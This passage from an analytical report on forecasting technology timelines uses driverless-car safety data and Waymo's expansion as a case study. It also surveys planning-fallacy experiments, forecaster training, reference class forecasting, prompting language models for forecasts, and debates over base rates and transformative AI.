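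| Waymo, 2026 | Not stated | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The rates in the third row follow from a Waymo statement reported by Loupia (2026) in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Waymo said its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,026. The last row comes from Waymo's safety page.

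The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96 percent fewer of these with injuries than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer in which an airbag opened (76 to 98 percent). It also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 types.

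All of these figures come from Waymo except those from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. For the underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers read the description of each Waymo crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They compared the crashes that met this test with those that human drivers did report. People don't report every crash they should, so this comparison is probably a little unfair to Waymo.

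The IIHS result rests on 64 crashes, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. If we treat the human rate as exact and allow only for chance, the true reduction is between 60 and 76 percent. The differences between cities were larger than that range. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Single-vehicle crashes were 85 percent less common, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often and were rear-ended 40 percent less often, Smart Cities Dive reports.

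The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two limits of the IIHS study. In those years, Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways, where 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. The cars also often drive empty, so fewer people are present to be hurt. This is a real problem for counts of injury crashes, but an empty car can still injure a pedestrian. By March 2026 Waymo's cars had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, so empty seats can't account for most of the difference. None of these results applies to Tesla or any other company.

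### RAND's calculation and fatal crashes

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to measure them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, worked out how much in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If a car causes or suffers deaths at a rate of p per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is about e^(−pn). To be 95 percent confident that the car's rate is below the human rate, that probability must be no more than 5 percent when p is the human rate. This gives:

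required miles = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The requirement rises to 435 million miles if one death occurs and 578 million if two do. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so fewer than four million miles without one would be enough for the same comparison.

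Waymo passed 275 million miles in 2026, but one of its cars had already been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another car died. Waymo's software was not at fault, but the human rate in the formula includes every death regardless of fault. If this death is counted, Waymo has not yet driven far enough to pass the test. The human rate is also a national average that includes freeways and rural roads, so it isn't the right benchmark for a city taxi. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries, but the evidence on deaths alone is still limited.

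Waymo opened its service near Phoenix about six years before it had driven 275 million miles, and it drove most of those miles while carrying paying customers. Anyone who treated that distance as a condition for opening a service would have expected a much longer wait. Kalra and Paddock did not predict a longer wait, but concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before launch and that regulators would need other methods.

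### Perrone's model

Paul Perrone, who runs the driverless-vehicle company Perrone Robotics, went further and turned required miles into dates. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, uses a reliability-growth model, a tool that engineers developed for military equipment. It assumes that the failure rate falls as a power of the miles driven, because engineers fix the faults they find:

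failure rate = α × s × t^(−β)

Here t is the number of miles driven so far, α is the starting failure rate, and s is the average number of deaths in a fatal crash. The exponent β measures how fast the system improves. Setting the failure rate equal to a target and solving for t gives:

required miles = (α × s / target rate)^(1/β)

Perrone sets a target of one death per 100 million miles and uses s = 2 for robotaxis. He first illustrates the formula with a starting rate of 0.01, then uses 0.0001 for his forecasts. He calculates the years in the last column by multiplying the miles by 0.9, to allow for the kind of roads robotaxis use, and assuming a billion test miles a year.

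| β | Required miles, α = 0.01 | Required miles, α = 0.0001 | Years of testing, α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10^21 | 2 × 10^14 | 195,000 |
| 0.4 | 6 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^10 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^8 | 0.4 |

Perrone set the exponent β to 0.4 without fitting it to any data on driverless cars. A slightly higher value reduces 51 years of testing to under five months, and a slightly lower one makes driverless taxis practically impossible. The formula therefore adds almost nothing to what the forecaster already believed about β.

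The model's second bottleneck is computing power. Perrone assumes that a robotaxi must plan for up to 55 moving objects at once, and that the work doubles with each extra object. After allowing for shortcuts, he concludes that cars need 340 times the computing power they had in 2024, an increase he expects to take 21 years. Adding a final test and five years for production and approval, he predicts broad use of robotaxis in 2081. He predicts a revenue service, which demands less of the car, in 2051.

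When Perrone published these dates, on 31 December 2024, Waymo was already selling driverless rides in several cities. He did not count them because the service relied on remote staff and operated only in limited areas. His definition of a revenue service allows "minimal" remote help without giving a number, so it is unclear whether four stops per 100 rides would qualify. But 2051 was decades too late as a forecast of when people could pay for a driverless ride. His computing estimate was also wrong, since Waymo's cars were managing city traffic without the hardware he thought they would need. It is too early to judge his date for broad use.

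We can also test the formula against Waymo's safety record. With Perrone's values for robotaxis, it predicts about 38 deaths over the first 271 million driverless miles. Waymo's published rate implies only about three crashes with a serious injury or a death over that distance. But Perrone also counts simulated miles, and Waymo had simulated more than 15 billion by 2020. If the formula starts from that total, it predicts about five deaths over the same distance. The prediction depends mostly on how much a simulated mile counts relative to a real one, which the model doesn't determine.

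### Which indicators gave early warning

Some useful evidence was available years before Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area in February 2026:

| Evidence | Date | Years before the tenth area |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo sells rides with nobody at the wheel to a small group near Phoenix | Late 2019 | About 6 |
| Waymo opens that service to the public | October 2020 | 5.4 |
| Driverless miles have risen sevenfold in under a year, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers | October 2023 | 2.3 |

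Removing the human driver was the earliest good sign. A company that does this accepts responsibility for every mistake the car makes, which it doesn't do by releasing a video or a test report. But it was a poor guide to timing, since almost three years passed between the Phoenix opening and round-the-clock paid service in San Francisco. It was also a poor guide to which company would succeed, because Cruise removed its drivers too and still failed.

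Growth in driverless miles was more useful for predicting timing. In July 2023, when Christiano made his accurate forecast for the tenth city, Waymo's mileage was already climbing steeply. Growth combined with a low injury rate was stronger evidence than either alone, because a company can add miles quickly by taking risks or keep its crash count low by hardly driving.

Plans and permits have been less reliable. In February 2026 Waymo said its new funding would help it enter more than 20 additional cities that year, but by the end of October it had added nine in the United States. The area covered by its California filings more than tripled in the third quarter, to 18 counties, after the state approved its expansion. Hubbard calls this "a statement of intent more than a measure of growth", because the filings don't show where in those counties anyone took a ride.

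## Experiments on whether base rates improve forecasts

Kahneman's curriculum story shows that planners can overlook past cases, but not that considering them would improve their forecasts. To test that, researchers have had some forecasters consider past cases, let others forecast as they normally would, and compared the results. They have done this with students' assignments, world events and, more recently, language models. Considering past cases often makes people less optimistic, but it improves their accuracy less often, and only modestly.

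### Theses and Christmas shopping

Kahneman and Tversky used the term *planning fallacy* for the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured it in 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses. On average, the students expected to submit in 33.9 days but took 55.5, a slip factor of about 1.6. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. The students also predicted a date assuming everything went as badly as possible, and about half missed that one too. The averages exclude four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

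The forecasts were still informative, because students who expected to take longer usually did. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.77. Multiplying each student's forecast by the usual ratio of actual to forecast time would probably have given better predictions than using only the forecasts or only the average delay.

Planning in more detail can make the bias worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* describes an experiment in which the same psychologists asked one group of people exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only when they would finish, said about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

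People are also too sure of these forecasts. In another of the 1994 studies, students were on average 74 percent certain that they would finish an academic project by the date they predicted, but they finished only 37 percent of the projects by then. When another group of students thought aloud while forecasting, about 71 percent of their thoughts were about how they would do the work and 7 percent were about past projects, nearly all of which had gone well.

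### Connecting past work to the present task

Buehler and colleagues then tried to make people use their past experience. They randomly divided 123 students into three groups and gave them a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. The control group forecast when they would finish. The recall group first reported how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and the researchers told them to keep this in mind. The third group reported the same thing, then worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern. They described a plausible way this could happen before making their forecast.

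| Group | Students | Forecast (days) | Actual (days) | Average error in either direction (days) | Finished by the forecast time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 41 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recall only | 42 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recall and connect | 40 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Recalling the past made no clear difference by itself. Students in that group reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but forecast that they would finish this assignment several days early. Connecting those memories to the current assignment removed the average bias, because some forecasts were now too late and cancelled out those that were still too early. The typical error was still about two days. The experiment also can't show that memories of past work made the difference, because imagining any slower scenario might have had the same effect.

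Relying on the past alone would have been worse. The students' usual pattern implied they would take about nine days, but they took less than seven. The researchers did not know why. Perhaps students put off an hour-long tutorial less than their other coursework, which would make that coursework a poor reference class.

Yudkowsky's essay recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects took, because outsiders are often much more accurate than the planners. Buehler and colleagues asked another 123 students to forecast when the control group would finish. These outsiders predicted 8.5 days on average, which was 1.7 days too long, while the control students' own predictions had been 1.3 days too short. The outsiders' average error was also larger, at 2.7 days compared with 1.8, though that difference could be due to chance. However, the outsiders had no experience of the assignment.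 Thomas, in a thesis on how people estimate task times, found that people who had already done all or much of the same task estimated its duration more accurately. Experience of the same task is a much closer comparison than experience of other assignments.

### Training forecasters in a tournament

The best evidence that a short lesson can improve accuracy comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The team randomly assigned participants to receive training or not. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for all four years.

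The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from comparison classes (also called reference classes), average several estimates, use statistical models and avoid common biases. In the first year, a separate group had scenario training instead, which taught them to question their assumptions, identify the main causes and imagine the best and worst cases.

| Year | Training | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Improvement |
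|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability, including comparison classes | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenarios | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | Both combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | Expanded version | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | Expanded version | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Lower scores are better. The tournament used Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. On a yes-or-no question this gives twice the score defined earlier, so a forecaster who always said 50 percent would score 0.5.

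An improvement of 6 to 12 percent is a good result for an hour of training, and it appeared every year with new questions. The comparison is slightly weaker than a pure randomised experiment, because Chang and colleagues counted only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year. If training affected who answered that many, that could account for some of the difference.

These results don't show that comparison classes caused the improvement. In the first year, which offers the most direct test, scenario training helped just as much as training that included comparison classes. Both may have worked by making people think harder. Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often, making 4.3 forecasts per question in the third year compared with 1.9 for the others. The researchers attributed part of the gain in the first and third years to this extra effort.

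Other evidence favours comparison classes. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of ten taught principles they had used to explain a forecast. Only comparison classes were associated with significantly better accuracy. The 580 explanations that mentioned them had an average score of 0.17 on an adjusted scale where lower is better, compared with 0.42 for all explanations with a box ticked. Considering other people's perspectives and reviewing past mistakes were associated with worse accuracy, the latter probably because people reviewed their mistakes after a forecast had gone wrong.

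But forecasters chose which principles to use and reported their own choices. Good forecasters may simply use comparison classes more, and people may use them mostly when reliable statistics are easy to find. Comparison classes appeared in fewer than one in ten of the trained forecasters' explanations, even though the training recommended them.

### Uplifts for roads and railways

Large public works have long run late and over budget. In 1957 the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to open it in early 1963 for $7 million. According to Buehler and colleagues, a scaled-down version opened in 1973 for $102 million. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned Kahneman and Tversky's advice into a method for correcting such estimates, called *reference class forecasting*. *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020) outlines its three steps. The forecaster chooses a class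 of past projects broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, records how each project turned out, and places the new project within that distribution.

For costs, the outcome to record is the overrun, the percentage by which the final cost exceeded the estimate. The forecaster decides how much risk of overspending is acceptable and reads off the matching overrun, which becomes the *uplift*:

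budget = estimate × (1 + uplift)

Suppose a city estimates that a new tram line will cost $200 million, and ten comparable lines had overruns of −10, 0, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 80 and 150 percent (all figures are invented). Five of the ten had overruns of 20 percent or less, so adding an uplift of 20 percent, for a budget of $240 million, gives the city about an even chance of staying within budget. Eight had overruns of 50 percent or less, so an 80 percent chance requires an uplift of 50 percent, for a budget of $300 million. A 90 percent chance requires $360 million, and that last increase depends on a single past project, the one with an 80 percent overrun.

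The same arithmetic works for delays, since a 50 percent uplift on a schedule is a slip factor of 1.5. The method assumes planners will keep underestimating as they did before. If they have already added a reserve for overruns, adding the uplift counts the same risk twice.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues first applied the method to the costs of transport projects in 2004, and planners have since used it for dams, sports arenas, and oil and gas projects. Friesdorf reports that tests support its use for reducing time and cost overruns. Fewer overruns help governments budget, but they are weak evidence of accuracy, because any increase in a budget, even one chosen at random, makes cost overruns smaller and less frequent. A better test is whether the average gap between forecast and final cost shrinks, counting overestimates as well as underestimates.

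In four experiments on everyday projects, Friesdorf asked people to list several similar projects from their past, recall how early or late they had finished each one, and then forecast a current project. In three of the four, this made their forecasts less optimistic. The last experiment recruited 484 American adults with projects due in about two weeks. Among the 273 with usable results, people who forecast in the usual way finished an average of 0.44 days later than they had forecast. Those who used their past projects finished an average of 0.42 days earlier than forecast, so their average error was almost as large but in the opposite direction.

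The forecasts also became no better at predicting who would finish early. Among people who went through the full procedure, the correlation between forecast and actual times was only 0.09, compared with 0.33 to 0.50 in the other groups. Friesdorf suggests that people made a crude adjustment for lateness in general instead of using the details of their own records. They also recalled those records from memory, whereas a transport planner can look up what past projects cost.

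### Prompting language models to use base rates

Researchers can test advice more easily on language models than on people, because they can put the same question to a model with and without the advice. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. A plain prompt asked only for a probability, and each of the others added an instruction or changed the wording. The table shows how much several of them changed the Brier score, on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

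| Instruction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Reason in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so starting from a base rate improved them by about 5 percent. That is close to the smallest yearly gain people got from training. But with only 100 questions, none of the gains was statistically significant. The only significant effects were the two harmful ones at the bottom of the table. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising instructions and added two models built to reason at length, and again found no prompt that reliably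 helped.

The failure of the Bayesian prompt is surprising, since Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine a base rate with evidence. But the result is only as good as the numbers used, and the models had to supply those themselves. Their forecasts under this prompt were on average 20 percentage points away from 50 percent, compared with 13 under the plain prompt, so they may have become overconfident. Greater confidence can't be the whole explanation, because step-by-step reasoning also made the forecasts more confident without making them less accurate.

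This was a hard test of base rates, because the prompts gave the models a question but no data. A model told to start from the historical frequency had to recall or guess it. The models are also old, and newer ones may respond differently. Better models seem to improve forecasts much more than better prompts do. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested newer models on 464 questions. The best models' Brier scores appeared to beat the human crowd's but were still well behind those of a group of expert forecasters. A year earlier, models had struggled to come close to the crowd.

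### From short questions to new technologies

Most of this evidence is about the near future. The student projects took days or weeks, and the language models' questions resolved within a month. The Good Judgment Project's questions were generally about events more than a month but less than a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Public works take years, but planners can compare them with many finished roads and railways. A forecast of transformative AI may look decades ahead and has no close precedent. A researcher who repeated the training experiment today with questions thirty years ahead would have to wait until 2056 for the scores.

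Part of the reasoning probably carries over, because plans leave out unforeseen delays and a longer project has more time to run into them. But the failure rate is hard to estimate from only a few past cases. If 40 of 100 similar projects failed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 30 to 50 percent. If two of five failed, the rate is still 40 percent, but the interval is about 5 to 85 percent.

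Driverless cars are closer to the second situation. Only four of the company claims examined earlier came true late, with slip factors from 1.3 to 3.6. An uplift meant to have an 80 percent chance of being long enough would have to use the largest of these slip factors, from Musk's forecast about Tesla taxis. It would still leave out every claim that has not come true.

It is also less clear which way to correct AI forecasts. Students finish later than they expect on average, so moving their forecasts later removes a known bias. AI forecasts have missed in both directions, and moving the superforecasters' date for an olympiad gold later would have made it less accurate.

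## Which past cases count, and what a bad record can override

A common reply to a technology forecast is that such forecasts have failed before. In full, the argument has three premises:

1. The earlier forecasts resemble this one in the ways that affect accuracy.
2. Their errors mostly ran in one direction.
3. The evidence for this forecast is no better than the evidence for those was.

If the past cases are similar to this one, their forecasts erred in the same direction, and today's evidence is not much better than the evidence behind them, this forecast probably errs in that direction too, and we should correct it. If the past cases are not similar, we can learn little from their record. If they are similar but the forecasts erred in both directions, the record is a reason to be less certain, but not to expect a later date. If today's evidence is much better, the record is still a starting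 point, but the evidence may outweigh it.

### The argument in 2016 and 2023

In 2016 companies were announcing that driverless cars would arrive around 2020. In 2023 Christiano's median estimate was two and a half years until driverless service in ten large cities, and Musk expected full self-driving from Tesla by the end of the year. The discounting argument is stronger against some of these forecasts than others.

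| Premise | Company launch dates, 2016 | Service in ten cities, 2023 | Self-driving Teslas, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past cases are similar | Doubtful, since few driverless dates had come due | Partly, since the companies that failed had no public service when they made their forecasts | Yes, the same company had made the same claim |
| The errors ran one way | Yes for famous AI forecasts, no for technology in general | Yes, too early | Yes, too early |
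| The evidence is no better | Yes, companies had only test drives with a person at the wheel | No, Waymo had sold driverless rides to the public since 2020 | Yes, every Tesla still needed a supervising driver |
| Discounting was right | Yes | No | Yes |

In 2016 similarity was the weakest premise. None of the ten company forecasts scored earlier in this report had come due, so a sceptic had to cite failed forecasts from elsewhere, such as Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would do any human work within twenty years. Technology forecasts in general would not have helped, because Fye and colleagues had found that the predicted dates were too late as often as too early. It was still right to discount the companies' dates, but the better reason was that the companies had little evidence. Nobody knew what Google's rate of one human takeover every 5,100 miles implied about a service with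 no one at the wheel.

By 2023 sceptics could point to a record of failed forecasts, which counted heavily against Tesla but much less against the spread of a service that already existed. Better evidence for the technology did not support every company equally. Cruise also had cars with nobody at the wheel that summer, but it lost its driverless permits in October.

### One forecast, many classes

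Suppose we want the probability that Waymo will open in a new city by the date it has announced. The launch belongs to several classes: Waymo's launches, all driverless launches, launches in snowy cities and projects that need a regulator's approval. Each class may have a different success rate, and nothing about the launch itself determines which one we should use. This is the *reference class problem*. Critics usually raise it against the theory that a probability is a frequency, but Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other theories of probability face versions of it. Hájek's answer is that a probability is always relative to some condition, such as the launch being one of Waymo's, though a forecaster still has to decide which condition to use.

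Choosing the narrowest class doesn't solve the problem. Each added detail makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them, until the class contains only the launch we are trying to forecast.

People who make thousands of predictions can avoid much of this problem by trial and error. An insurer, for example, can group drivers in different ways and keep the grouping that best predicts claims. But the arrival of a new technology is an individual case. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when there are many predictions, but can't solve it for an individual case.

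The choice of reference class can move a forecast by years. The table shows what several classes imply for Christiano's July 2023 median forecast, which put the tenth city at the end of January 2026.

| Reference class | Its record | Corrected date for the tenth city |
|---|---|---|
| Company launch dates for driverless cars | Late claims took about twice as long as forecast | Mid-2028 |
| Safety-critical machines (military vehicles and weapons) | Forecasts did worse than those about information technology | Later, by an unknown amount |
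| Technology forecasts in general | Too early as often as too late | No change, but a wider range |
| Forecasts of AI results in mathematics | Results took 0.2 to 0.4 times as long as forecast | January to July 2024 |

The tenth metropolitan area opened on 24 February 2026, so Christiano's uncorrected date was more accurate than either corrected date. Some of the mathematics results came after 2023, but Steinhardt's contest had already produced a factor of 0.2 by then.

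A person who denied that ten cities would have the service by 2026 was also making a forecast, but of a different class, the confident claim that something will not happen soon. Such claims belong in the record alongside the optimists' failures, and their results are mixed. Timothy Lee has almost certainly won his bet against a driverless trip from Washington to Philadelphia, but superforecasters nearly ruled out an olympiad gold by 2025, and Perrone's date for a robotaxi business was decades too late.

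### The dispute over "outside view"

Vague language makes it easy to pick a convenient class without noticing. In a 2021 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the group that wrote *AI 2027*, argued that people should stop saying "outside view" and "inside view". Two years earlier he had studied the research on forecasting tournaments and urged people to use the outside view far more. Since then he had noticed people, himself included, giving that name to many different methods. His examples are about AI, but the methods all have counterparts in driving:

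| Method that people call the outside view | Example about driverless cars |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | "Late claims took twice as long as forecast, so I'll double this one." |
| Extrapolating a trend | "Driverless miles have risen sevenfold this year, so they'll keep climbing." |
| Averaging several methods by feel | "I'll give the survey half the weight and my own model half." |
| Correcting for a bias | "Engineers are optimists, so I'll add three years." |
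| Deferring to many people | "The median in the survey is 2027." |
| Distrusting strange claims | "A taxi with nobody in it sounds like science fiction." |
| Starting from a prior, even an intuitive one | "That just seems unlikely to me." |

His list for "inside view" is just as varied. It includes detailed causal models, expertise in the subject and trust in a few well-informed people. A model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra appears on both lists.

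Kokotajlo thinks all these methods are sometimes useful. He objects that people use the evidence for reference classes to justify the other methods, and he guesses that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class. Bias correction is one of his examples. In Flyvbjerg's method, forecasters use past projects to set the size of the correction. Someone who adds three years to a forecast because engineers are optimists chooses both the bias and the size of the correction by intuition, and may have ignored biases in the other direction.

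He also criticises the habit of averaging an outside estimate with an inside one, using intuitive weights and allowing only experts to have an inside view. Tetlock, drawing on the best tournament forecasters, instead advises breaking a question into parts, starting from a base rate for each part where possible, adjusting cautiously, then looking for other perspectives and repeating the process.

Some readers defended the broader term. One argued that most of these methods are alike in relying on how often claims or trends of a given kind hold up, instead of modelling what causes the event. Political experts who trusted their own causal stories did badly in Tetlock's research, so even a crude statistical check may be an improvement. This reader thought the real mistake was to talk about "the" outside view as if there were only one.

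The same reader gave an example of a loose class that deserved more attention. Some people had argued that AI reached the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers matched an insect's brain in computing power, so AI should reach human intelligence when computers match a human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared AI to insects in 1988, and Brooks's research programme in the 1990s aimed to go from insect-level to human-level machines. People making the newer argument should perhaps have been more cautious, since clever people had formed the same impression before. Another reader replied that some of the old comparisons might have been passing remarks meaning little more than "pretty dumb". If so, they are poor matches for a more careful estimate.

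Kokotajlo's advice seems right when much depends on the forecast. Another person can check "Late driverless-car claims took twice as long as promised" but not "on the outside view, it will be late." The term "outside view" does little harm in casual conversation, as long as people can say which cases they mean when asked.

### When a causal model should win

Yudkowsky, responding to the same essay, proposed a rule for telling a reference class from an analogy. If the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another, the comparison is only an analogy. He pointed out that the experiments supporting forecasts from past cases used cases that plainly belonged together, such as a person's Christmas shopping in different years. One reader answered that the distinction is a matter of degree, since even treating this Christmas like the last ten requires a judgement.

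Yudkowsky also worries that a loose analogy will stop people from thinking about causes. In his example, the founder of a company whose product he disguises as snowshoes assumed that it could grow no larger than the average maker of flippers, the nearest established industry. But the customers wanted snowshoes for a different purpose and had few alternatives, so the size of flipper companies was a poor guide to demand. Yudkowsky wanted the founder to work out who would benefit from the product and what stood in the way of growth. He also argues that two people who insist on different reference classes can't settle their disagreement by repeating their base rates. They need a causal model to discuss which similarities affect the outcome.

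He gives the first Moon rocket as a case where a model worked without a record, since engineers plotted its course before anyone had flown one. But they used laws of motion that people had tested for centuries, and nobody has comparable laws for when technologies arrive. Perrone's model of robotaxi testing was detailed and causal, but its dates were much less accurate than those from simply doubling the companies' announced timelines.

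Yudkowsky wants people to test their models by making predictions in advance. This suggests that a causal model should override a base rate to the extent that it has already correctly predicted things that could have gone otherwise. The claim that software could replace the driver had passed few such tests in 2016, but by 2023 it had passed an important one near Phoenix.

### The burden of proof

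Some people go further than discounting and say that a claim is so strange that only overwhelming evidence could support it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tries to work out when this is reasonable. In 2021 he put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Many people's first reaction, including his own, was that this was too wild. He thinks such reactions usually come from a simple way of looking at the question that makes the claim seem unlikely. For example, a founder who expects to build the next Google belongs to a class of perhaps millions of founders, nearly all of whom will not. That class gives a low prior probability, and the burden of proof is to provide enough evidence to overcome it.

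Bayes' rule can express that burden as the likelihood ratio needed to get from the prior probability to the claimed one. The table gives this ratio for Karnofsky's estimates that there is a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 and at least a 15 percent chance that this is the most important century in history.

| Starting point | Prior probability | Claimed probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
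|---|---|---|---|
| This is one century out of 100,000 | 0.001% | 15% | About 18,000 |
| A civilisation that spreads across the galaxy will begin in one of the next 1,000 centuries | 0.1% | 15% | About 180 |
| People have worked on AI for some decades without success | 20% by 2100 | 67% by 2100 | 8 |

The burden is about a hundred times heavier in the first row than in the second, although the claim is the same. Karnofsky rejects the first starting point because humanity would be near the beginning of any very long future and its technology has only recently begun to develop quickly, but he accepts that the second leaves a real burden. The ratio of 8 in the last row is approximate because the 20 percent comes from his own foundation's report on artificial general intelligence, a slightly different target.

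Karnofsky also considers the complaint that people have repeatedly promised human-level AI. A review by the same foundation found that such optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. A second wave in the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks. If that is right, the record contains one large shared error rather than many separate ones, and it justifies only a modest discount to current forecasts.

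He gives more weight to economic history. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and he says this makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036. But growth has sped up over a much longer period, so extrapolating from all of history gives a different answer from extrapolating from the last 200 years.

Karnofsky argues that many of these objections are too general. Some people will live through the most important century, and they would be wrong to dismiss everyone who told them so. A rule of never believing launch dates for driverless cars has the same flaw. It would have been right about nearly every company for a decade, but wrong about Waymo's opening near Phoenix.

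In *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (Marginal Revolution, 2022), Karnofsky wrote that estimates using so little detail are basically a way of rebutting the idea of a giant burden of proof. That conclusion is fair and limited, because it removes a reason for ignoring the evidence without showing that the evidence is good. He added that there were almost no specific arguments for transformative AI arriving after 2100. This is weaker support than it sounds, since people who expect nothing unusual seldom write reports about it.

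### Evidence about one's own reliability

Past failures can be evidence against a forecaster's reasoning as well as against the technology. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen describes *higher-order evidence* as evidence about how reliable or accurate one's own thinking on a topic is likely to be. *First-order evidence*, such as crash rates for driverless cars, is about the topic itself. A forecaster who learns that most people who made forecasts from crash rates were wrong has gained higher-order evidence.

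In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz imagine an anaesthetist, Anton, who studies complicated medical evidence and correctly concludes that a patient needs dose B, not dose A. The hospital's cook then confesses to putting mushrooms in Anton's breakfast, and says they distort reasoning so much that doctors who eat them choose the right dose only 60 percent of the time. The mushrooms were in fact harmless, but Anton has no reason to suspect this. The facts about the patient haven't changed, but it would be reckless for Anton to remain almost certain that dose B is right.

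Roger White, in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012), asks whether people should treat their own beliefs like the readings of an instrument. He discusses a simple rule, without fully endorsing it:

confidence in a conclusion = expected reliability in reaching it

Expected reliability is the average of the levels of reliability a person thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. If Anton thought he was equally likely to be 60 or 90 percent reliable, his expected reliability would be 75 percent. He must estimate it without using the reasoning whose reliability he is judging. Otherwise he could argue that B is the right dose, that he chose B, and that the mushrooms therefore can't have affected him.

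The main objection is that the rule discards good reasoning. Suppose Anton's colleague Anna studies the same evidence, makes a mistake and chooses dose A, then hears the same story about the mushrooms. Under the rule, Anton should be 60 percent confident in B and Anna 60 percent confident in A, and both are fully rational regardless of what the medical evidence supports. Schoenfield (2015) says in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* that this makes rationality "too cheap", because in many cases people would only have to match their confidence to their reliability, however badly they had reasoned.

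Sliwa and Horowitz change the rule so that the 60 percent applies to whichever dose the evidence actually favours. Under this rule, Anna should be 60 percent confident in B, and she is irrational if she favours A. Schoenfield replies that it is hard to see why doubts about Anna's judgement should make her favour the dose she judged to be wrong. The rule is also hard to use as advice, because Anna would not have chosen A if she had known which dose the evidence favoured.

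According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen defends the general approach differently. On his view, Anna may respond correctly to the warning about the mushrooms, but this doesn't undo her earlier mistake. Anton is still more rational than she is because he got both steps right.

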